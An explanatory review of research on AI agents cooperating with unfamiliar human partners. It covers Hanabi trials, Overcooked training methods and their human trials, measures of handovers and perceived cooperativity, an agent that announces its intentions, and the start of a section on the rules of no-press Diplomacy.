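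The researchers explained the experts' reaction with the psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts make decisions by recognising familiar kinds of situation. An unpredictable partner creates situations they do not recognise, so their experience is less useful. In support, they noted that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. This is weak evidence, because the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 and 0.19, and a difference that small means little in a study of this size.

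The choice of agents is a more serious limitation. The study compared one trained network with one hand-written program, so it cannot show that people prefer rule-based agents in general. SmartBot might be unusually pleasant to play with, or the Other-Play network might have been unusually irritating. The study also had no human partner for comparison, so it did not measure how far SmartBot fell short of a person.

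The 29 participants played 87 games with each agent. That was enough to detect a strong preference but not to prove that the agents were equally good, since a modest difference in average score could easily have gone unnoticed. Random variation in the decks also added noise. Of the five participants whose total scores differed most between the agents, four did better with Other-Play, but the one with the largest difference did better with SmartBot.

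Prejudice against machine learning is an unlikely explanation, because participants did not know which agent was which. The short trial may have mattered more. Three games might have been enough for a player to find the Other-Play bot annoying but too few to learn its habits. The researchers listed more games as one possible extension of their study.

The result for trust also depended on how the researchers asked. Participants trusted SmartBot more when they compared the agents directly, but their answers to "I do not trust the agent" after individual games did not differ significantly. People may find it easier to express distrust when they have a better partner in mind.

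### Seeming human

In 2019 Liang and colleagues tested a Hanabi agent based on implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning. A listener works it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant. For example, someone who asks whether there is any petrol nearby and is told "there's a garage round the corner" can infer that the garage is probably open. An agent can similarly interpret a Hanabi hint by inferring why a helpful partner would have chosen it.

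Players were more likely to mistake the implicature agent for a human than they were the comparison agent, apparently because its rules were based on ordinary reasoning about hints. The implicature agent averaged about 15 points with people, roughly as many as Other-Play did with the board-game club. The comparison is loose because Liang and colleagues recruited their players from online gaming communities and the two trials used different conditions.

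This was the only significant result that Liang and colleagues reported from their survey questions, and it does not show that players liked the implicature agent more. A player might take a partner for a human beginner and still prefer a more competent machine.

### Measuring perceived cooperativity

Surveys that ask about trust or liking can miss some of what makes a good teammate. *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024) proposed two additional measures. Perceived cooperativity is how capable and cooperative a partner seems during a shared task, and teaming perception is the sense of working together as a team. A pilot study with Hanabi suggested that people rated rule-based and learned agents differently on these measures, but the results were preliminary and descriptive.

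*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Players could communicate only through the game's own hints. On the cooperativity questionnaire, students rated, for example, whether their partner had made clear what it wanted to achieve, from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

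The human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. Piers and the human partners differed by only 0.23 standard deviations, while Piers and Rainbow differed by 1.22. On the item closest to predictability, Piers and the human partners both averaged 3.7 and Rainbow averaged 2.3. People can therefore find a simple program about as predictable as another person, at least in a game with so few ways to communicate.

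The researchers told students whether their partner was a person only after the games, but before the questionnaire. Some students may have given a person more credit than a machine for the same play, which may have affected the small gap between Piers and the humans. This cannot explain the large gap between Piers and Rainbow, because the students knew that both were artificial.

The students' ratings of Rainbow may reflect its narrow training more than the fact that it learned from experience, so they do not show that people dislike learned agents in general. Rainbow had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and agents trained this way tend to make more mistakes with other partners. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow agents with various rule-based partners. Most learned to play well only with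 partners they had seen in training, but training with one partner produced a much more general way of playing.

The questionnaire also does not clearly separate cooperation from skill. Across the 2026 study's Hanabi games and chatbot tests, perceived cooperativity had an average correlation of 0.74 with perceived competence. Attig and colleagues expected a strong link, since a partner must be reasonably competent to cooperate well, but it means a low rating could reflect poor play, confusing play or both. The Lincoln Laboratory trial separates the two somewhat better, because its scores were similar while opinions differed.

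### Predicting which agents people will like

Trials with people are slow, so developers would benefit from a way to predict human preferences before recruiting anyone. Some of the researchers behind the 2021 comparison looked for one in a 2025 study. They found that the diversity of the agent's actions, strategic dominance, and the agent's ability to team with other AI agents all predicted people's preferences better than the human-AI team's final score did.

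Strategic dominance concerns whether an agent makes moves that are clearly worse than an available alternative. In Hanabi, these dominated moves include losing a playable card or wasting one of the team's lives. Attig and colleagues cite evidence that people rate agents lower when they make such moves. A player can recognise these mistakes immediately, whereas the final score also depends on the deck and the player's own decisions. The player may remember a wasted card even if the team recovers and finishes with a good score.

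The link with other AI agents is more surprising, because Other-Play had the best cross-play score of any Hanabi agent when the researchers chose it for the 2021 trial. But that score came from games with other Other-Play agents, and Lucas and Allen found that even the best Other-Play agents scored much lower with partners trained by different methods. Human partners also differ from the agent, so testing it with a wide variety of agents should predict human preferences better than testing it with near-copies.

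The researchers suggested that their correlations could help shape rewards for training agents to work with people. This would rely more heavily on the findings than choosing among existing agents would, because a measure that predicts preferences now might stop doing so once agents train to maximise it. For example, an agent rewarded for a particular level of action diversity could reach it by varying moves in ways that no partner finds helpful. Researchers would need new trials with people to check whether the trained agents were better liked.

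## Overcooked agents trained for partners they have never met

Overcooked has no hint moves like those in Hanabi, so each cook must work out the other's plans from where they walk and what they carry. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the game, which later researchers have used to compare many ways of preparing agents to work with unfamiliar partners.

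### The kitchen game

Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles and counters. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a game often lasts 400 steps. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with the tile in front, for example by placing an onion on a counter. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen but can't send messages.

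Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk round a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where the cooks can pass onions across the central counter instead of carrying them all the way round.

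A good partner has to notice what the other cook is doing, even when it isn't the best thing to do. Suppose one pot holds finished soup and another still needs an onion. The person is better placed to add the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the person seems to be going for a dish. An agent that expects perfect play will assume the person is about to turn back for the onion, so it will go for a dish too, and nobody will add the onion.

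### Training with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play with one another and kept about 16 games for each kitchen. They divided the games into two sets and used behaviour cloning to train an imitator on each. They then trained the agent with one imitator and tested it with the other, an unfamiliar partner that stood in for a human. The imitators sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

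The agent then learned by trial and error to maximize its score with the first imitator. In early attempts, agents often let a competent imitator do all the work and never learned to cook well. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore started with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the imitator.

In the human trial, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained with the imitator, one by self-play, and one in a group of three agents that practised with one another. The imitator-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

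That result depends partly on the researchers' decision to drop 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person seemed more interested in testing the agent's limits than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, it played as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The imitator-trained agent was more flexible: it kept to the shorter path when going to collect soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions. The trial compared only scores,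 which do not show how much of the adjusting people did.

### Practising with partners of varied skill

Collecting human games takes time and money. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to train an agent without them, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved three versions of each: untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then trained with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

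Training partners from different random seeds varies their arbitrary habits, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet. Including versions saved earlier in training also varies their skill, which turned out to matter more. The agent and a human proxy averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but 4.7 when the researchers trained the agent only with fully trained partners. In tests with untrained partners, the same change lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks helped only when the earlier versions were left out.

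In the human trial, 114 people each played several games with different agents in different kitchens. After every two games, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than self-play, a jointly trained population and an agent trained with a human imitator, and people strongly preferred it to all three. Asking for direct comparisons was a good choice because in Lincoln Laboratory's Hanabi trial, a difference in trust appeared only when players compared the agents directly.

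Limited human data makes the comparison with imitator training less conclusive. Strouse and colleagues collected only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and split them between the training imitator and the proxy. They reported broadly comparable results with the imitation method, but that method might have done better with more human data.

### Generating partners and recognising them

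Even 96 saved partners are a small sample of the ways to play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which generates new partners from a model of existing ones. The model has two parts. An encoder reads a record of one player's behaviour and compresses it into a short list of numbers, z, which can reflect habits, preferences or style. A decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts that player's next action. Training looks for the model with the largest value of

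average log-probability of the player's actual actions − β × (distance between the encoder's distribution for z and a standard bell curve),

where β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes close to a simple, known distribution, so that a code drawn at random usually produces a plausible player. The researchers can then discard the encoder. At the start of every training game they draw a new z, and the decoder plays the partner it describes.

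More training partners did not always produce a better agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compared several methods by pairing agents from separate runs of the same method. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA agents averaged 74 points, Fictitious Co-Play agents 107 and self-play agents 32. In Coordination Ring, the averages were 142, 166 and 41. If the partners in the original records all play similarly, GAMMA's decoder has little to generalise from.

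State blocking creates variety more deliberately. It trains partners that lose points for being near a randomly chosen situation, such as a cook standing in a certain spot, so they have to find another way to do the job. It gradually stops choosing situations that the task requires. Agents trained with these partners averaged 168 in Counter Circuit and 316 in Coordination Ring. In a trial with 40 people, these agents scored higher than the earlier methods in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions with people per delivery and received the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

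TALENTS, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar generative model to recognise partners during play. It groups the codes into a few types of strategy and trains an agent to respond to each type. When the agent meets a stranger, it estimates the person's type from their actions and keeps revising the estimate, so it can adjust if they change their approach. Li and colleagues reported that TALENTS scored higher than earlier methods with both people and unfamiliar agents. A GAMMA agent can also respond differently to different partners, but it isn't given a list of types. An explicit list makes the agent's estimate easier to inspect, but the agent may misjudge a person whose style isn't on the list.

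### Varying the kitchen

More than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of them test an agent in the kitchen where it trained. In Cross-Environment Cooperation, Jha and colleagues (2025) instead train an agent in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and serving areas in different places. The agent's only training partners are copies of itself, a method called self-play. A memorised routine doesn't work in a kitchen the agent has never seen, so it has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. Jha and colleagues found that training across many kitchens made a self-play agent better at cooperating with new people as well as in new kitchens.

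Agents trained this way can still develop private conventions. Zhang and colleagues used a simple game in which two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents did well when the goals moved but worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goals and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and goals.

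The second group of agents was trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. It first trains several self-play agents across random kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then practises in a random kitchen with a partner drawn at random from this fixed set of saved versions. Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens without much success, so Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent predicts, at every step, what the kitchen will look like next. To do this well, it must anticipate its partner's move. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores when separately trained agents played together.

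Their human trial, published in November 2026, compared Cross-Environment Co-Play with five other methods: Fictitious Co-Play; Cross-Environment Cooperation; MEP and CoMeDi, which encourage greater variety among training partners; and PACE, which rewards the agent for identifying its partner. Each of the 73 participants was randomly assigned to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one 200-step game with an agent from each method, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than each of the other five. Its agents had never trained in either kitchen, while agents from the four methods that do not vary the kitchen had trained specifically for the one in which they were tested.

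After each game, participants rated the agent on a five-point scale. They rated Cross-Environment Co-Play higher than the other methods for adapting to them, and lower for getting in their way and frustrating them. Participants also rated the agent's consistency, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe consistency as one of the method's advantages. Adaptation and consistency may conflict, since an agent that changes its behaviour to suit its partner can seem less predictable to someone who doesn't know why it changed.

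The researchers also looked for evidence that the agent adapts to its partner. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion while the nearer pot contains one onion and the farther pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually uses the nearer pot, apparently because such a partner is likely to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to use the farther pot, which ensures that at least one soup starts cooking. The researchers could also estimate a partner's level of training from the agent's internal activity. For human partners, this estimate loosely matched their self-reported Overcooked experience.

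Greater variety among the training partners cannot fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners acted in the same situation, with 0 meaning that they all acted alike. Across the five original kitchens, the CoMeDi partners scored 0.43 and the Cross-Environment Co-Play partners only 0.30. The number of kitchens and the prediction task probably explain much of the result.

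Each participant played only one short game with each agent, so the trial provides little evidence about whether people would get used to the weaker agents. Both kitchens were loops in which cooks easily block each other, which gave a particular advantage to agents that were good at staying out of the way.

### When the partner is out of sight

In all these trials, both cooks could see the entire kitchen. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026), Yang, Jeong and colleagues let the cooks see only the area around them, and identified two problems this creates for methods like GAMMA. Partners with different habits can look alike when much of what they do is hidden, so the generative model produces less varied partners. The agent also has to act without knowing where its partner is or what they are doing.

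Their method, PIP, deals with the problems separately. To improve the generated partners, the researchers first train an encoder that combines what both players can see. They then train a second encoder, which has only one player's view, to produce similar codes. To help the agent during play, they add networks that estimate where the hidden partner is and what that partner will do, in the next few steps and the longer run. The simulator supplies the correct answers for these estimates during training, but the agent relies on what it has seen during play.

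The main tests used a burrito kitchen, where cooks chop, grill, boil and assemble ingredients and each cook sees a 7-by-7 window. In the most open layout, GAMMA averaged 163 points with unfamiliar simulated partners. Better generated partners alone raised the average to 182, and the estimates of the hidden partner alone raised it to 183. Both raised it to 249. The estimates helped most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight.

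In the human trial, 66 people played a two-minute game with each of three unnamed agents. The ratings use a seven-point scale. The third method, GOAT, is a version of GAMMA that searches for difficult training partners, ones that do much better with copies of themselves than with the agent.

| Human trial in the burrito kitchen | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
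| People who ranked it first (of 66) | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| Predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Adaptability | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Dividing up the roles well | 3.09 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Overall teamwork | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

People found PIP, which learns to predict its partner, more predictable. An agent that anticipates where someone is going may make fewer sudden changes of direction. But all the ratings rose together, so people may simply have liked the agent that helped them score more.

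The rankings of these methods are hard to combine across studies. In each human trial described here, a method developed by the researchers who ran the trial performed best. None of the three trials from 2026 included the winning method from either of the other two.

### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions?

An agent can fail with a stranger because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the stranger creates a situation that the agent never saw in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most failures in the original Overcooked are of the second kind. In their experience, the agents that Carroll and colleagues released can break down even in Cramped Room if a person leaves plates on several counters. The agents may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although they have all the skills needed to make another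 soup.

A variation on the Cat and Dog game makes the distinction clearer. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and the game lights the even-numbered one for a cat and the odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob can therefore identify the pet whichever button Alice presses, so the two don't need to agree on a signal. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random answered correctly with every partner.

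Gessler and colleagues then tested the idea in Overcooked. They trained ten self-play agents, let every pair play together and saved every tenth state (the positions of the cooks and all the objects). Each agent then went back to practising with copies of itself, starting its games from the saved states. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times. The agents therefore met situations that other agents had produced without ever training with those agents. The table gives average scores, and its cross-play scores come from pairing agents from separate runs of the same method.

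| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | With saved states: self-play | With saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and no pair failed completely. In Forced Coordination the gap almost disappeared. Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in the two loop-shaped kitchens, so unfamiliar states were not the only cause there. Part of the 71-point gap arose because some agents found faster routines with their own copies, but the loops also let cooks choose a direction. Some of the self-play partners that Zhang and colleagues trained preferred to go clockwise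 round Coordination Ring, while others preferred anticlockwise.

The experiment is stronger evidence of what is wrong with the agents than of how to fix them. All ten agents used the same pool of states, which came from games with the partners they would later face in the test. A designer cannot collect such states from a stranger in advance. Sharing the pool may also have made the agents' habits more similar.

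Earlier results support the argument to some extent. Fictitious Co-Play gained more from unskilled partners, who leave the kitchen in unusual states, than from additional fully trained ones with different network designs. Carroll and colleagues had considered the same explanation in 2019 but thought it unlikely, partly because of an experiment with a planning program. The program recalculated a nearly perfect plan for both cooks at every step, so no state could be unfamiliar to it. It still did badly with the human proxy, mostly because it planned for a partner as efficient as itself, an error about the partner's skill that neither unfamiliar states nor clashing conventions can explain.

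OvercookedV2 is also the name of the new benchmark that Gessler and colleagues built to require more coordination. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and in the new layouts only one of them can see which recipe to make. The wrong dish can cost 20 points. The six layouts come in three pairs, each posing a different problem:

- In the grounded coordination layouts, the informed cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe. Placing an ingredient on a counter as a signal costs nothing, but a stranger may not understand it. This is the Cat and Dog game in a kitchen.
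- In the test-time protocol layouts, there is no such button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to use this feedback to agree on signals during the game.
- In the demonstration layouts, they get neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand the hint.

In these kitchens, practising from saved states was not enough to make agents work well with unfamiliar partners. In the simpler button layout, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their training partners and −55 with others, and the extra practice raised their average with others only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play did best with others, at 46, but averaged only 64 with copies of itself. In the larger feedback layout, no method averaged more than 23 with others, compared with 194 for self-play agents with their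 own partners. Scores varied enormously between pairings, so small differences between methods mean little. In the simpler demonstration layout, practising from unfamiliar states raised scores with others from 36 to 112, so those states were still a large part of the problem there.

Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the button layouts because it trains agents to rely on grounded information. They expected it to struggle where the cooks must agree on signals during play. They did not include it in their comparison, and they tested AI agents only with other AI agents. They also noted that Fictitious Co-Play might have scored higher with more training partners, as they had used a fairly small group. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* uses the same six layouts to test agents that write code.

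## Whether Overcooked agents cooperate or work alone

Two players can score highly in Overcooked without helping each other. In Counter Circuit, each can walk round the loop and make soup alone, and the team earns the same 20 points whoever did the work. A person can also make up for an idle or inflexible partner by doing more. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often one player used something the other had provided.

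### Counting useful handovers

The measure borrows a notation called STRIPS from automated planning. It describes an action a by three lists of facts: pre(a), which must be true before a player can act; add(a), which the action makes true; and del(a), which it makes false. Two actions by different players are interdependent when the earlier one, a, supplies what the later one, b, needs:

add(a) ⊆ pre(b).

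Suppose a cook in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the central counter. This makes "onion on counter" true and "counter empty" false. A few steps later, the other cook picks up the onion, which requires "onion on counter" to be true. The two actions form an interdependent pair because the second requires a condition that the first made true.

The pair counts as constructive, meaning a useful handover, only if the onion ends up in a soup that the team delivers. The first cook also must not get the onion back in the same state, and the second must not have held it in that state before. Otherwise, two cooks could raise the count by passing one onion back and forth.

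The measure tracks objects, so it misses other kinds of cooperation, such as stepping aside at the right moment. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) notes that players also need to avoid collisions and duplicated work, such as both fetching a dish when only one soup is cooking.

### What the agents did with people

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP and COLE. All the agents had trained for high scores with varied simulated partners. The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study, and most had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 rounds, some in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and others in Forced Coordination, where it is required.

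In the table, an "offer" means that the person put down an item the agent could have used.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful handovers | Offers not taken up | Forced Coordination: score | Useful handovers | Offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
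| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Scores and useful handovers had a correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The correlation in Forced Coordination is high largely because the onions and dishes are on one side of the kitchen and the pots on the other, so three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. The averages for all four agents there work out to almost exactly four useful handovers per 20-point soup. In Counter Circuit they range from about 0.4 to 0.9, and Fictitious Co-Play, which scored lowest, had the most per soup.

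The count of offers may include times when people put an onion down just to free their hands. Even in Forced Coordination, where the team can't score without handovers, the agents left about two in five offers unused, but they left far more unused in Counter Circuit.

One test used a scripted partner, so the partner's plan was known. In Counter Circuit, the script kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to cook and serve. COLE averaged 36 points and 0.6 useful handovers, compared with about 4.4 handovers if both cooks had followed the plan. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play used none of the onions and delivered no soup, even though a cook in this kitchen can make soup alone. The agents may never have met counters covered in onions during training, which would fit the kind of breakdown that Gessler and colleagues described. If so, failing to recognise an offer of help was not the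 agents' only problem.

The participants had a better opinion of their partners than the handover counts would suggest. In the extended version of the paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) report that people in Counter Circuit gave the agent an average of 3.33 out of 5 for responding to their attempts to work with it, and 3.31 for trying to work with them. Both averages are slightly but significantly above the neutral score of 3. The researchers conclude that such impressions are a poor guide to whether a team actually cooperated. People may also have noticed help that the handover counts leave out, such as an agent getting out of their way.

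The same uncertainty affects the trial in which Zhang and colleagues asked 73 people whether each agent had adapted to them. High ratings show that players found an agent cooperative, but the players may have done much of the adapting themselves.

### When working alone is the best play

Some of the results support the objection that a lack of handovers is not a fault in an agent if cooking separately earns just as much. Paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, although COLE made 10.2 useful handovers and HSP only 1.8. With a human proxy, HSP made fewer useful handovers than COLE (4.5 against 7.5) but scored more (160 against 100). When Biswas and colleagues trained agents from three of the methods with a bonus for useful handovers, the agents made more of them, but their scores stayed about the same.

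Working alone is also safer with a stranger. Putting onions on the counter wastes time if nobody picks them up, so it makes sense only if the partner is likely enough to respond. The same is true of using the lamp in the Cat and Dog game.

The best play still depends on what the partner is doing. When the scripted cook only supplied onions, the sensible response was to cook them, but none of the agents did so reliably. Each scored less than half of what it had earned with a copy of itself, which is less than one cook's share of the soup, so its play is hard to defend as a sound decision to work alone. Comparing an agent's score with the best score possible with the same partner would be a fairer test than counting handovers.

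Researchers can also choose kitchens where high scores require collaboration "rather than independent solo routines", as *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) did. Scores in these kitchens are better evidence of cooperation, but they do not show whether an agent would help if it could also score well alone.

### Who adapts to whom

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) introduced software for running browser experiments with people and AI agents. To demonstrate it, they had people play 20 games of Overcooked with the same self-play agent in the Cramped Room layout. They analyzed 23 people after excluding those who were inactive or left the page. The team's score did not change significantly over the 20 games, but people delivered a growing share of the dishes. In a separate trial, 18 pairs of people improved steadily.

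The agent was no longer learning, so the change over time must have started with the people. They delivered a larger share of the dishes while the total stayed level, so the agent delivered fewer. People were taking over work that the agent could already do.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people would rather deliver a dish than fill the pot. The pay may have encouraged this, because participants earned a three-cent bonus for each dish delivered and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. The researchers also suggest that people kept learning but that the agent's skill hid their progress, since it could do most of the task alone. Yet two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per game, substantially more than the agent did with a person, so the mixed teams still had plenty of room to improve, whatever people had learned about the agent.

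Deliveries are only one part of the work, and McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a proof of concept. A stronger test of mutual adaptation would use an agent trained to expect it. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for a kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each cook, and the two must choose the same recipe without talking.

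They first trained a set of cooks to adapt to partners whose behaviour was fixed, then trained the final agent with these cooks. Because the cooks had learned to wait and see which salad their partner was making, the final agent learned to choose first, which it did in about four games out of five.

Twenty-five people played with the NestRL agent and with PACE, a method that trains an agent to identify its partner. Teams with the NestRL agent delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games, compared with 52.0 per cent for PACE. Their success rate also rose over each round of five games, while the rate with PACE stayed flat. People rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive, even though it had mostly led its partner in the simulations. An early, clear choice is easy to follow, which may have made people feel that the agent was responding to them.

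### Telling people what the agent is about to do

An agent can also make itself easier to follow by announcing its intentions. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether this helps. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

In their agent, a manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a worker makes the moves to carry it out. The agent can therefore report its current subtask directly, without a second program to infer it.

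Constant messages overwhelmed people in a pilot. The final version sent a message only if the person was in the way, or if the agent began an essential step, walked a certain distance or changed subtask. Messages were at least six seconds apart.

Most of the 38 participants were experienced gamers. Fourteen received no explanations, fourteen read them as text at the bottom of the screen, and ten heard the same words from a synthetic voice. Everyone played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit. They rated their workload after each game, and at the end they answered questions about the agent and how smoothly they worked together.

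| | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game (points) | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Only the difference in bond was statistically significant. Players without explanations scored somewhat higher than the other two groups combined (p = 0.14), while players with explanations improved faster (p = 0.09). The faster improvement may reflect a worse start. If scores rose in a straight line, the averages imply that players without explanations began at about 118 points and the other groups at about 100. By the last game, the audio group had caught up and the text group was still slightly behind. The messages may have distracted people at first, or the groups may have differed by chance.

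The evidence on workload is limited. Players who received text messages and those who received audio rated mental demand almost the same, at 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Fernandes and Sardinha say that workload did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, but their figures compare only text with audio, so they do not show how much either kind of message added to the workload of playing without messages. Some players in the text group also missed most of the messages. One was watching the middle of the screen and noticed them only in the last game.

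The lower bond in the audio group probably has to do with the agent saying one thing and doing another. Its manager chooses a new subtask at every step, so the agent could announce one job and then switch to a different one. A player in the text group noticed this. Fernandes and Sardinha argue that speech makes an agent seem like a partner making commitments, so people mind more when it does something else. By contrast, a player with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends." The argument is plausible, but the audio group had only ten people. Voice quality also varied between browsers, and a poor voice could have lowered the ratings by itself.

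Having the agent state its intentions did not measurably help people coordinate in this experiment, though a sample this small could reliably detect only large effects. There is no good evidence that extra workload explains the lack of measurable benefit. A more basic problem is that the agent might drop its stated choice at the next step, so its partner could not rely on it when planning. Communication was also one-way, and one player complained of being unable to tell the agent to act differently.

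Letting people reply to an agent can make the game harder for them. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 68 people with an agent driven by a language model in a burger kitchen based on Counter Circuit. Players who could exchange messages with the agent had the lowest scores, averaging about 164 in their best games, while those with no messages had the highest, at about 179. Players moved with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send a message, and most sent fewer than one per game. They said that sending messages added to their workload and that they mainly watched what the agent did. Some who could read the agent's messages found them useful for avoiding duplicated work, but in a game this fast, that benefit may not have been worth the attention it took.

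A display can reduce that burden by putting the information where people are already looking. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), researchers trained a separate program to predict the agent's next few moves and drew them as arrows and icons in the kitchen. Fernandes and Sardinha cite this work as evidence that showing predictions can improve coordination. The arrows also give the player a short sequence of moves to plan around, rather than just the name of the current subtask.

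## Diplodocus and silent Diplomacy: staying close to human play

Only one player can win a game of Diplomacy, but players need each other's help to make much progress. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they can form and break alliances only through their moves. An agent therefore has to cooperate with strangers even though either side may later attack the other.

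### The rules, and how to signal without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each power begins with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

On each turn, all players secretly write an order for every unit they have, then reveal the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. All units are equally strong, so one unit can't push another out of a province without support. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an army in Marseille supporting another army's move from Paris to Burgundy. The army in Marseille can do this because it could have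 moved to Burgundy itself. The support fails if another unit attacks Marseille. Once a year, players with more centres than units can build new units in their home centres, and players with fewer centres than units must disband some units.

Experienced players often agree to a draw. In the main studies, a player with C centres then scores

C² ÷ (the sum of the squares of everyone's centres).

Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score about 61, 24 and 15 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

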